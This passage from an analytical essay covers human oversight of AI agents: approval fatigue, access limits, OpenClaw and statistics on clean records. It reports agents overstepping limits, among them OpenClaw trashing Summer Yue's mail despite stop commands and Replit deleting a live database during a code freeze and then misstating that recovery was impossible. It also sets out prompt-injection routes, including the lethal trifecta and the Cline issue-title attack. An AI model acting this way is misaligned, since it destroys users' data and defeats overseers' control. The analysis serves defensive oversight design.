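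People already seem to pay more attention to risky or unexpected requests. In their October study, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. But 77% said they look more closely when the agent wants to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected.

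A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described having three hours to deliver code and shipping it after a test, without reading any of it. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a long record of approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline, and that software shouldn't treat it as evidence of what the user wants in future.

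Reviewers of finished code also tend to become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks people who review agents' pull requests. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% approved more over time and the rest approved less. Reviewers also put less effort into their comments, which suggests that the leniency came more from habit than from a justified rise in trust.

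Yan's experiment, however, is mild evidence that fewer prompts don't make people more careful. For one group of participants, a model automatically allowed eight of the 18 actions and left the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, for the person to decide. This group approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% for people who faced all 18 prompts. But the prompts took only about two minutes in total, which is hardly long enough for anyone to get tired.

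Another group in the same study tried to save time by setting rules in advance. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, they could tell the assistant to always go ahead, always ask first or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions until the assistant was working, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach it asked about. Yan assigned some of this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison with the others is less reliable. Still, the participants seem to have wanted to decide case by case but been reluctant to refuse.

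### Prompts that don't show what will happen

Even a well-rested reviewer can approve something harmful if the approval prompt doesn't reveal the harm. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing file access, leaving out cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. ("YOLO mode", from "you only live once", is a common nickname for bypass mode.) Of these reports, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described a working attack or a weakness that could lead to harm.

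Failures of human review contributed to 105 of the reports. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved a prompt that gave the user too little information, with some reports in both groups. One prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks like routine installation, but the script can contain any instructions, and the user can't tell from the command what they are. Longer commands may be no clearer, because the user has to work out what dense code will do to her files.

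We can't tell from the 80 reports how dangerous automatic approval is, because we don't know how many sessions ran with it and caused no trouble, and people rarely report those publicly. We also can't conclude that bypass mode adds little risk just because the 80 reports are 28% of the total and a similar share of Claude Code sessions, 25%, start in that mode. The reports cover 13 products and an earlier period, and bypass sessions may be shorter or longer than others. Some of the harm was serious, though. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases involved files or secrets that the user could not recover.

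Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent work without interruption while the file system holds back its changes. The user then reviews the actual changes to her files and accepts or discards them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using this file system succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. Discarding changes can't undo a password leak, so the agent still needs the user's approval before it reads sensitive files.

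### Developers who know the risks

Wu and colleagues tested whether developers who check an agent's code carefully also check its actions. In the survey of 203 developers mentioned earlier, which ran in August and September 2026, they asked how often each developer approved seven types of agent action without close review. The sample included 124 developers recruited through social media and referrals and 79 recruited through a paid research platform. These were the developers left after the researchers screened out nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicate, rushed or suspicious.

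Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. Among all respondents, 36% often approved use of the internet or connected services this way, the highest share for any type of action, and 21% often approved reading passwords and other sensitive files, the lowest. Reviewing code is quite separate from checking actions before approving them. A developer can return to code later, but to judge an approval prompt she has to predict the effect of something that hasn't happened yet and may leave no trace in the code.

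The link mentioned earlier between knowing about incidents and approving without close review comes from 193 of these developers. Of the 147 who knew of an incident or worrying practice, 103 often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 20 of the 46 who knew of none. The odds of doing so were about three times as high among those who knew. After Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long each developer had used agents, and for how each was recruited, the odds ratio was 2.76 (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78).

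The survey can't establish whether hearing about incidents makes developers careless. Everyone answered once, so some may have formed their approval habits before they heard about any incidents. The adjustment also covers only what the survey measured. For example, developers in a busy, well-connected team might hear about every incident and also have no time to read prompts. Some respondents may tend to say yes to questions, although dropping the 12 who gave the same answer for all seven types of action didn't change the result. To establish a cause, researchers would have to tell a random half of a group of developers about an incident and then watch what everyone approved.

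Approving without close review can also be sensible if the action is familiar or the developer has good backups. But neither developers who worried more about the risks nor those who gave their agents more autonomy were more likely to use safeguards, so it is less plausible that they approved without close review because they had other protections.

Some of the findings fit the agency-cost account badly. An operator who weighs the burden of checking against the possible harm should check more when the stakes are higher. Yet the 65 respondents who work on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than the others did, for six of the seven types of action. Differences between developers also explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they allowed, while differences between activities such as testing and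 security explained only 2%. Habit and temperament seem to matter a good deal. It may also matter that the person who approves an action is often not the one who would pay for the damage. An employee who approves prompts on her employer's behalf is in much the same position as Jensen and Meckling's manager.

Her supervision takes effort even when it takes little time. In the same survey, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. Half admitted they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

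### The case for keeping people in the loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accept that approval prompts work badly, but they argue for improving human oversight rather than removing it. Agents are useful because nobody has to specify their steps in advance, but this also means that no test before release can cover everything they might do. Someone has to judge their actions while they work. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, add that an agent can act quickly across many systems, so a small mistake may spread through a whole workflow.

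Mitchell and colleagues' main claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its human operator gets, so he is least prepared when the machine fails and he has to take over. Someone who mostly approves an agent's work may gradually lose the knowledge needed to spot a bad decision. The programmer's calculation leaves out this loss of skill because it appears only years later.

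It also leaves out how AI companies may use the approvals. They often train models on signs of user satisfaction. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if companies treat a tired operator's click as evidence that the action was good, they may train agents to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that win approval. One operator's careless approvals would then make agents harder for everyone to oversee. She has little reason to consider this harm, since almost all of it would fall on other people.

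They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often while the agent is still working through a plan. They also doubt that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary, partly because the training relies on human ratings that may themselves be careless. Much of their evidence for lost skill comes from other uses of AI and automation, such as essay writing, and it isn't yet clear how quickly or how much people who supervise agents lose their skills.

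Mitchell and colleagues propose changing both the software and the job. The software could show related actions together and ask the reviewer to write down her own view before she sees the agent's, though they concede that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. Employers could limit shifts, have people do some work without AI, and stop rewarding reviewers for sheer output. All of this costs money. A hospital or a bank could probably afford it, but a freelance programmer has nobody to share shifts with.

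The disagreement is partly about whether an attentive person notices things that an automated check misses. Anthropic's testers added almost nothing to the automated check, but the planted commands were obviously dangerous, which may be the easiest kind of harm for software to recognise. An operator also knows what she wanted, which the check can only infer. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Anthropic's users likewise reject plans far more often than commands. Even Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

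Mitchell and colleagues propose, among other things, planting known errors among an agent's requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. They suggest this mainly as a way to notice when a reviewer needs a break, and they warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance. But it would also give an operator a catch rate for her own staff and systems, which she could use in place of the 13.6%.

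## Limiting what an agent can reach

Each approval prompt takes some of an operator's attention. She can also decide once, before the agent starts, which files, accounts and money it can access. She then worries less about how likely the agent is to misbehave and more about how much harm it could do if it did.

The harm an agent could do is often easier to estimate, and to change, than the likelihood that it will do harm. If someone who runs payroll gives her agent a copy of the records without account numbers, the agent can still match payments but can't leak the numbers. A person then has to add the numbers before each payment, which uses up some of the time the agent saves.

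Limiting what an agent can reach reduces L in the expected-loss rule. If L is small enough, the operator doesn't need to know p or trust the agent at all. Suppose an agent sorts its operator's mail and orders her stationery, which saves her $150 a month after the agent's price. It pays with a prepaid card that she tops up to $100 each month. Even if it wasted the whole balance every month, she would be $50 ahead, as long as it could do no other damage.

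### Limits and instructions

An operator can run the agent on a separate machine with its own accounts, so that it never sees her files. She can let it read data but not change it. She can also cap its spending and keep backups, so that recovering from a deletion takes only an hour or two. But the backups have to be somewhere the agent can't reach, or it may delete them along with the originals.

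Giving an agent a separate account limits the possible loss, but the agent can still lose everything in that account. Landymore, in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, mentions an OpenAI researcher who set up an agent with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet. He claims the agent gave everything in the wallet, worth $450,000, to a stranger who begged for money.

Telling an agent never to delete anything doesn't limit what it can reach, because it is still able to delete. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four popular personal agents, all of which keep some of their instructions in text files. The language model reads these files but may disregard them if later text contains conflicting instructions. They propose treating the model as an operating system treats an untrusted user, with separate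 software deciding what it may open. In all four agents, the check on file access ran with the same privileges as the part that handles incoming text, so an attacker who takes over that part may also be able to get past the check.

### Three levels of access to email

People often want help with email because they have already fallen behind. *Wrangling my email with Claude Code* (jlongster, 2025), a developer's account of setting up an agent to handle email, describes a backlog so big that the developer got used to ignoring it and missed opportunities as a result.

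A hypothetical consultant spends 90 minutes a day on email, 30 reading and sorting it and 60 writing 30 replies. An agent that can only read her email might cut the reading and sorting to 10 minutes by summarizing it. If the agent can also draft replies, she might spend 30 seconds checking each one instead of two minutes writing it. If it can also send replies and delete unwanted mail itself, she might spend only five minutes reviewing what it did.

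| The agent may | Time saved per day | Worst loss | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 20 minutes | It passes private mail to an outsider, if it has any way to send text out | No |
| Read and draft | 65 minutes | The same leak, or a harmful reply that she sends without reading it properly | She can discard a draft but can't recall a sent reply |
| Read, draft, send and delete | 85 minutes | It writes to her clients in her name, forwards confidential mail or empties the inbox | Sent mail, no; deleted mail, usually, from the trash or a backup |

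In this example the consultant gets most of the benefit without letting the agent send anything. Letting it send would save her another 20 minutes, but she would lose the chance to stop a bad message before a client reads it. The middle level protects her only if she reads the drafts, and after a few months of 30 a day she may be approving them with little attention, as tired developers do with commands. If her email service grants drafting and sending as a single permission, she is again relying on the agent to follow an instruction not to send.

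She could divide the last level further. The agent could be allowed to move mail to the trash but not empty it, or to send replies only to people she has chosen.

A tutorial by the web hosting company Hostinger, *How to build an AI email assistant with OpenClaw*, recommends starting at the first level, with a morning briefing that needs only read access and one messaging channel. Whether this is harmless depends on what else the agent can do. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, content from strangers, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three. Any agent that reads email has the first two, but it lacks the third if its summaries can reach only the operator.

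### OpenClaw

The personal agent OpenClaw shows what happens when many people make these choices for themselves. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software engineer, built the prototype in an hour by connecting WhatsApp to Claude, according to TechTarget's *OpenClaw and Moltbook explained*. He released it in November 2025 as free, open-source software. It runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. It can clear an inbox, manage a calendar, check in for a flight, control a web browser and run shell commands. It also starts on a schedule and can act without a new request. Users can add "skills", packages of instructions and programs, many of them written by strangers.

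Pirch and colleagues explain that to do all this, OpenClaw needs keys for a paid language model, logins for the user's accounts, local files and third-party plugins. It also inherits the permissions of the computer account it runs under, so on an ordinary laptop it can open whatever the owner can.

The project spread quickly. TechTarget reports that by early February 2026 it had over 200,000 stars on GitHub, which people use to bookmark or endorse a project. Pirch and colleagues put the figure above 360,000 in May, making it the sixth most-starred project on the site. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts it above 370,000 by August, so most of the growth had happened by late spring. Stars don't measure how many people run the agent or what they let it access.

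Security researchers found problems almost as quickly. Pirch and colleagues counted more than 100 published vulnerabilities, five of them critical. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. In a post that Krebs on Security quotes, he wrote that a stranger could use a badly configured page to read the owner's credentials and months of private messages, and to message the owner's contacts as the owner.

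O'Reilly also advises OpenClaw on security. In Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, he says that he would "by no means" give such an agent unfettered access to his business, and that no perfectly secure set-up exists. Yet in his post he called these agents useful and said that the economics made wide adoption inevitable whatever the security trade-offs. His answer to the risk is to restrict what the agents can reach.

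Landymore reports that executives at Meta and other companies banned OpenClaw from work machines. Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies warned staff against installing it on office devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine, although thousands of people had attended a training session on it run by a health research centre in Shenzhen.

### Why access grows

In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that more access makes AI agents more fun and interesting but also more dangerous. An operator who removes the dangerous access therefore also loses some of the usefulness.

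An agent's first task may need very little access, but the tasks that naturally follow need more. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a summary of recent conversations and a to-do list. The agent only needs to read messages to do this. The obvious next request is to carry out some of the items on the list, such as scheduling a meeting or sending a follow-up, which requires permission to write to the calendar and send messages.

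The danger of a new permission depends on the permissions an agent already has, so each one can look small on its own. Suppose the consultant's agent already reads her mail, and she now lets it open web pages to check train times. Looking up trains is harmless and the morning summary was mostly harmless, but the two permissions together complete Willison's trifecta. An attacker can now send her an email that instructs the agent to put private text into the address of a web page the attacker controls, and she might never notice the leak.

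Some OpenClaw users describe widening access in this way. Ma and colleagues quote one Reddit user who was arranging a phone number for the agent and "access to a debit card with access to capital". Other users gave the agent less ambitious work after repeated failures. Ma and colleagues drew these accounts from small samples of posts, so it is unclear which reaction is more common.

The software's default settings matter too, because many people never change them. James Wilson, an editor at the security news show Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that he wouldn't be comfortable running these agents without a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one), an isolated network and strict firewall rules. He thinks many people just install them on a laptop. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, included a sandbox (a closed-off space for running untrusted code) but left it off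 by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a brief summary of a report by The Register.

### What OpenClaw users wrote on Reddit

In a study released in September 2026, Ma and colleagues collected about 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April that mentioned OpenClaw. They used a language model to find first-person accounts and label each one with what mattered to the writer (a "value", such as autonomy, security or affordability), which part of the agent it concerned, and whether the writer described the value as met. This left 73,093 posts, of which 44,767 also described a consequence for the writer.

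The value was met in 67.7% of the 18,646 posts where the consequence was how well the agent did its task, compared with 10.7% of the 1,026 posts where the consequence was exposure to risk.

The second figure doesn't mean that agents harmed nine users in ten. A post received the risk label only if it reported harm or clearly anticipated it, so a low figure was almost guaranteed. Each post also received just one consequence label, so the two percentages come from different posts and perhaps different people. They can't show that the same user was both pleased with the results and worried about the danger.

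The writers of the risk posts mostly discussed access they had granted rather than harm they had suffered, and they had usually decided on that access when they installed the agent. One was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". Another complained that OpenClaw's standard settings left its control page open to anyone who found the computer's address, and listed four changes the owner had to make. These users seem to have been thinking about the worst the agent could do.

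One user ran OpenClaw on a rented Amazon server to keep it away from personal files. Agents with limited access were sometimes still useful. Roughly a tenth of the 73,093 posts were mainly about security, privacy and control over access, and these needs were met in 76.4% of those that described how a task went. But people whose restricted agent achieved nothing may have given up without posting.

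By contrast, in posts about the work of supervising an agent, the value was met only 29.4% of the time. Ma and colleagues think the timing explains much of the annoyance. Limits set beforehand and logs read afterwards don't interrupt anyone, but a request in the middle of a task needs an answer. For spending, they likewise recommend a ceiling that the agent can't exceed, because an alert comes only after the money is spent. One user had set an alert for when the agent read more than 40,000 tokens (the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge) and still couldn't keep it below 100,000 per message.

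All of this comes from people who tried OpenClaw in its first few months and chose to write about it, probably more often when something remarkable had happened. Ma and colleagues couldn't tell 50 posts by one person from single posts by 50 people. The machine labelling adds error. They checked the labels on the same 400 posts they had used to refine the categories, and the human checkers saw the model's answers before giving their own. The model scored between 0.60 and 0.92 out of 1, depending on what it was labelling, on a measure that counts rare labels as heavily as common ones. Risk exposure made up only 2% of the posts with a consequence, so its 10.7% is among the less reliable figures. Ma and colleagues also say their data don't show that narrower default access would have prevented any incident.

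### Summer Yue's inbox

In late February 2026, Summer Yue wrote on X that the AI agent OpenClaw had rapidly deleted email from her inbox while she tried to stop it. Yue directs research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Fortune (2026) reported that her post drew nearly 10 million views.

By her own account, she had tested the agent for weeks on a "toy" inbox of unimportant mail, and it had worked well. She then pointed it at her real inbox, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". In a reply that Willison (2026) reproduced, she explained that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. Compaction replaces earlier text in a long session with a shorter version, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Her instruction was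 lost in the process.

Her screenshots show the agent preparing to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of mail to keep. From her phone she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on until she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and ended its processes. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", which her longer messages evidently didn't trigger. The agent later told her that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. People can usually recover archived mail and anything still in the trash, so the lasting damage may have been smaller than the post suggested.

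Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said the weeks of success had made her overconfident. In replies quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but hadn't worked out whether she had missed one.

But these precautions were all instructions to the model, and the agent was able to delete mail the whole time. It needed only read access to suggest what to delete. With only that access, it would have deleted nothing even if it had lost Yue's instruction. She would then have had to delete the mail herself, or grant permission to delete once she had approved a list. A cap of 20 deletions an hour would also have helped, because she could have reached the Mac mini before the agent deleted much.

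While she used only the toy inbox, the agent could not damage anything that mattered. But if her explanation is right, the failure depended on the inbox's size, so the toy inbox was a poor test of how the agent would handle the real one. The agent apologised afterwards and said it had saved a rule to its memory that it must get approval before acting, but that rule was another instruction and did not limit what the agent could reach.

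### Leaks and harm to other people

Backups can restore a deleted inbox, but they can't retrieve a copy that a stranger has already made. Running the agent on a separate machine doesn't prevent a leak either if the agent needs private data on that machine to do its job. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent shared by several people may also carry information from one person's conversation into another's.

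Access limits also tend to protect operators better than anyone else, because operators set them with their own possible losses in mind. The makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, used an agent whose only job was to sort reports on Cline's GitHub page, and any GitHub user could trigger it. In January 2026, an attacker opened a report with an instruction hidden in the title. According to Krebs on Security, the attacker used the agent, along with several other weaknesses, to slip a malicious package into an official Cline update. Thousands of computers then installed a copy of OpenClaw with full access to the system, without their owners' consent.

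An agent that runs on a rented server and has no money or private files can still write to anyone if it has its own email address. It could send abuse to a customer or publish an attack on a stranger's reputation. To prevent that, the operator would have to restrict whom the agent can contact and where it can post. She would give up some of its usefulness to protect people she may never meet.

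## How experience changes what operators allow

Operators tend to loosen their oversight as they get used to an agent. They may have learned when it needs watching, or they may just not have had a serious accident yet.

### What Claude Code users do over time

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they have completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one unbroken stretch of the agent's work and typically lasts 45 seconds.

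Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. A new user who approves each action has little need to interrupt, because the agent already stops for approval. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong.

This switch probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Suppose each mode has a fixed interruption rate and sessions in both modes have equally many turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as bypass mode grows from 20% to 40% of sessions, the rate would have to be 1% when people approve by hand and 21% in bypass mode. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so experienced users probably interrupt more within each mode too. Anthropic suggests that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

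Interruptions are also a poor measure of safety. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other common cases, the user already had enough help, wanted to take the next step personally or had changed the requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but danger wasn't one of the common reasons.

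The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have wanted to let the agent run from their first week. Claude Code also made new users approve every action by default, so some of the rise may come from people finding a setting they would have chosen at the start.

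### Skill or complacency

Some evidence suggests that people learn to supervise well. Anthropic studied 400,000 sessions, some of which ran into trouble, such as a failed test. Of those, 15% recovered to a verified success when the user seemed expert in the task, compared with 4% for novices. Experts also handed over more work at once. Each of their prompts set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. But the study measured knowledge of the task, so a lawyer using an agent for the first time could count as an expert.

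Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models could explain both changes. Anthropic treats the fall in interventions as a good sign and the rise in customers' interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. Both readings may be right, but neither count measures whether people stopped the right things.

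Other evidence looks more like complacency. Anthropic's hired testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they answered more prompts. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), a survey that included 171 agent users and 65 non-users, found that people with more experience were more willing to take risks for a larger payoff and to trust the agent over themselves. They were just as worried as less experienced people about relying on AI too much.

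Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. Relying on the plan saves time, but agents don't always follow it. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 6,623 descriptions of agent failures from Reddit. In 11.5% of them, the agent departed from the expected course of the work, such as a plan the user had approved.

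If experienced users have become more skilled, they should catch a larger share of harmful actions than newcomers, even though they look at fewer actions. They should also save bypass mode for work that is easy to undo. If they have become complacent, the share they catch should fall, and bypass mode should spread to riskier jobs. Both changes could occur in the same person, who could easily get better at spotting a bad plan while getting worse at reading commands. Researchers could test this by planting the same kinds of dangerous command in the same people's work after 10, 100 and 750 sessions, and counting a command as caught if the person refused it or interrupted it in time. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) also calls for longer-term studies of how AI-assisted work affects people's skill at reviewing.

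### What a clean record proves

A developer who has run an agent 750 times without harm will naturally feel safer than she did at first. To see how much safer she should feel, suppose that each session has the same probability p of harm and that the sessions are independent. The probability of n clean sessions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a record as clean as hers would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

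(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, or 0.4% for 750 sessions. If she runs 2,500 sessions a year, she could still have 10 harmful ones.

The true rate may be far lower, but whether she can ignore the difference depends on how much a harmful session costs. If each one costs her $200 in repairs, ten cost her $2,000 a year, and she may reasonably stop worrying. If each costs $50,000, she can't rule out an expected loss of $500,000 a year from her record. To be confident that such sessions average no more than one per decade, she would need 75,000 clean sessions, or 30 years of work.

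The bound also depends on her noticing the harm. If she would notice only half of the harmful sessions, it doubles to 0.8%, or 20 sessions a year. The sessions may not be independent either. If she spent all 750 on the same small website, she has learned little about how the agent would handle a hospital's booking system.

### New models and wider access

The bound applies only to the agent that produced the record. If the developer's supplier replaced the model 250 sessions ago, the sessions since then alone give a bound of 1.2%, or 30 harmful sessions a year. The new model may well be safer, and she can reasonably give her earlier experience some weight, but she can't work out how much from her own log. At 2,500 sessions a year, she needs about three and a half months to reach 750 sessions with one model, and her supplier may release another before then.

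Wider access makes an agent's record weaker evidence of safety, even if the model stays the same. If the agent had no permission to delete anything during the 750 clean sessions, they are evidence about the harms it could have caused, but not about deletion. Summer Yue had a similar problem when she moved her agent from a toy inbox to her real one.

An operator who widens an agent's access because its record is clean is relying on a record that doesn't cover the new access. She could review the agent's use of the new permission closely for a while and start a new record for it.

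### Normalisation of deviance

Organisations were too reassured by clean safety records long before AI agents existed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for one way this happens. According to a definition cited in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (Schneier, 2016), people in an organisation get so used to breaking their own safety rules that they no longer see it as a breach, although outsiders do.

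Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. Hot gas wasn't supposed to damage them, but it did on several flights that returned safely. In Vaughan's account, engineers and managers examined the damage, found reasons to consider it acceptable, and gradually came to accept more of it. Before the launch, engineers warned that the O-rings might not work in the cold. The U.S. Army's *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm* says the engineers were overruled because of schedule pressure and the record of apparently successful launches. The shuttle broke up soon after launch, killing all seven people on board.

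The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last launch. By the 3/n rule, that record was still consistent with a loss rate as high as one flight in eight. The earlier launches were also in warmer weather, so they were weak evidence that launching on a cold morning was safe.

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI. Willison (2025) quotes his argument that companies treat a language model's output as reliable even though the model will not consistently follow instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they decide that "it worked last time" and relax or drop human oversight. Rehberger writes that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

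Willison had long wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a widely reported case of real economic harm. He comments that people can get away with lax practice until something goes wrong.

### When relaxing a rule is justified

Rehberger's comparison works best for prompt injection. If nobody attacked the developer's agent in 750 sessions, those sessions don't show how it would behave under attack. A criminal may also wait until enough people use an agent to make attacking it worthwhile, so the risk could rise even while no user has had an incident.

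The shuttle comparison works less well for ordinary mistakes. The shuttle flew only a few times a year, and a failure could kill everyone on board. A developer may run ten agent sessions in a day and can restore most of what she loses, so she gets frequent evidence about small errors at little risk.

The rules also differ. NASA's engineers were departing from their own standard for a part that kept the crew alive. Approval prompts are a software company's default for users it knows nothing about, and a user who turns them off may lose little protection, since Anthropic's testers caught few dangerous commands. Calling her choice deviance assumes that the default was right for her.

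Experience can also justify relaxing a rule. Suppose a bookkeeper checks the first 300 invoices her agent drafts and finds no errors. The error rate is probably below 1%. If she can fix a wrong invoice with an apologetic email, she can sensibly start checking one in ten. But suppose she checked only the first 20, got bored, and a year later cites 300 invoices with no known errors. She has good evidence about only 20 of them, so she can conclude only that the error rate is probably below about 14%. Customers would have reported some of the errors in the other 280, but they rarely complain about being undercharged.

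Checking isn't enough if the operator explains away what she finds. The shuttle engineers inspected the O-rings, but safe returns made the damage seem less alarming. A developer would make the same mistake if she counted a session as a success after her agent searched her files for a password she hadn't given it and then finished the job. If she counts it as a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate after 750 sessions rises from 0.4% to about 0.6%. More importantly, she has seen the agent do something that could cause her far more harm next time. She is less likely to explain away such behavior if she decides beforehand which results would justify looser oversight and which would rule it out.

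### Trust that matches reliability

In their 2004 review, Lee and See call trust in a machine "calibrated" when it matches what the machine can do. People can trust a machine too much and rely on it for things it can't do, or trust it too little and miss its benefits. By this standard, an operator who loosens her oversight may be correcting for having trusted the agent too little, provided it is as reliable as she now thinks.

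Lee and See also considered how precisely people's trust reflects differences in reliability, and whether people trust particular functions or the machine as a whole. An operator who lets her agent rename files unsupervised but keeps it away from the customer database has more specific trust than one who uses bypass mode for everything.

Experience helps operators much more with some kinds of failure than with others. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced agent users about 23 kinds of failure, with each person judging five. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it. Only five of 17 had known an agent to bypass a security control, and one of 14 had known one to expose private information. Participants rated these last two failures the most serious, and they generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice.

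An experienced operator may therefore have a good sense of how often her agent flatters her but almost no idea how often it leaks data. Some people who reported no leak may have missed one.

*Babysitting AI Agents* summarises research which found that users often regretted delegating when the agent exceeded what they had authorised, even when they rated its work a success. *Assistant or Actor* (2026) studied this kind of regret in 20 people who knew chatbots well but were new to handing tasks to an agent. A log that records only whether each task was finished would not show this regret.

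### The Replit database

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a media and events business for software companies. In July 2025, he was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. By SaaStr's account, Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, an order to change nothing, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent found that some database queries returned nothing, then ran destructive commands despite these instructions. The commands affected live data because Replit then used the same database for testing and live data, which SaaStr hadn't realised.

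Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told Lemkin the deletion couldn't be reversed, but that he recovered the data manually. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes him as saying he would "never trust @Replit again".

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund. Within 72 hours he announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones, make restoring data easier and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. SaaStr considered the separation the most important change. It keeps the agent away from live data by default, however the agent interprets its instructions. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

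Lemkin kept using Replit. SaaStr (2025) reports that within 125 days of starting, he had built more than ten apps with it, and people had used them over 750,000 times. He now called the agent part of his team, but he had also become more careful. SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer* recommends allowing a month for each app and spending 60% of that time on testing, and it warns that agents will invent data to please their users. Lemkin described himself as "Replit Fluent" because he knew the tool's abilities and limits well enough to plan an app around them.

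His case fits the learned-skill explanation quite well, although the account is his own and he has ties to Replit, whose executives have spoken at his conference. His change of course also makes sense if he still distrusted the agent, because he had got his data back, Replit had reduced the damage the agent could do, and he was getting a lot of useful software.

By 2026, he was running the business with three people and more than 20 agents, one of which sent marketing campaigns on its own. SaaStr (2026) advises new operators to review every output for 30 days and fix whatever process produced the bad ones. An agent that writes 20 emails a day would produce 600 in that time. If all 600 were good, the upper bound on the rate of bad emails would be 0.5%. But every fix changes the agent a little, so the operator should count only the emails written since the last fix.

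### What users do after a failure

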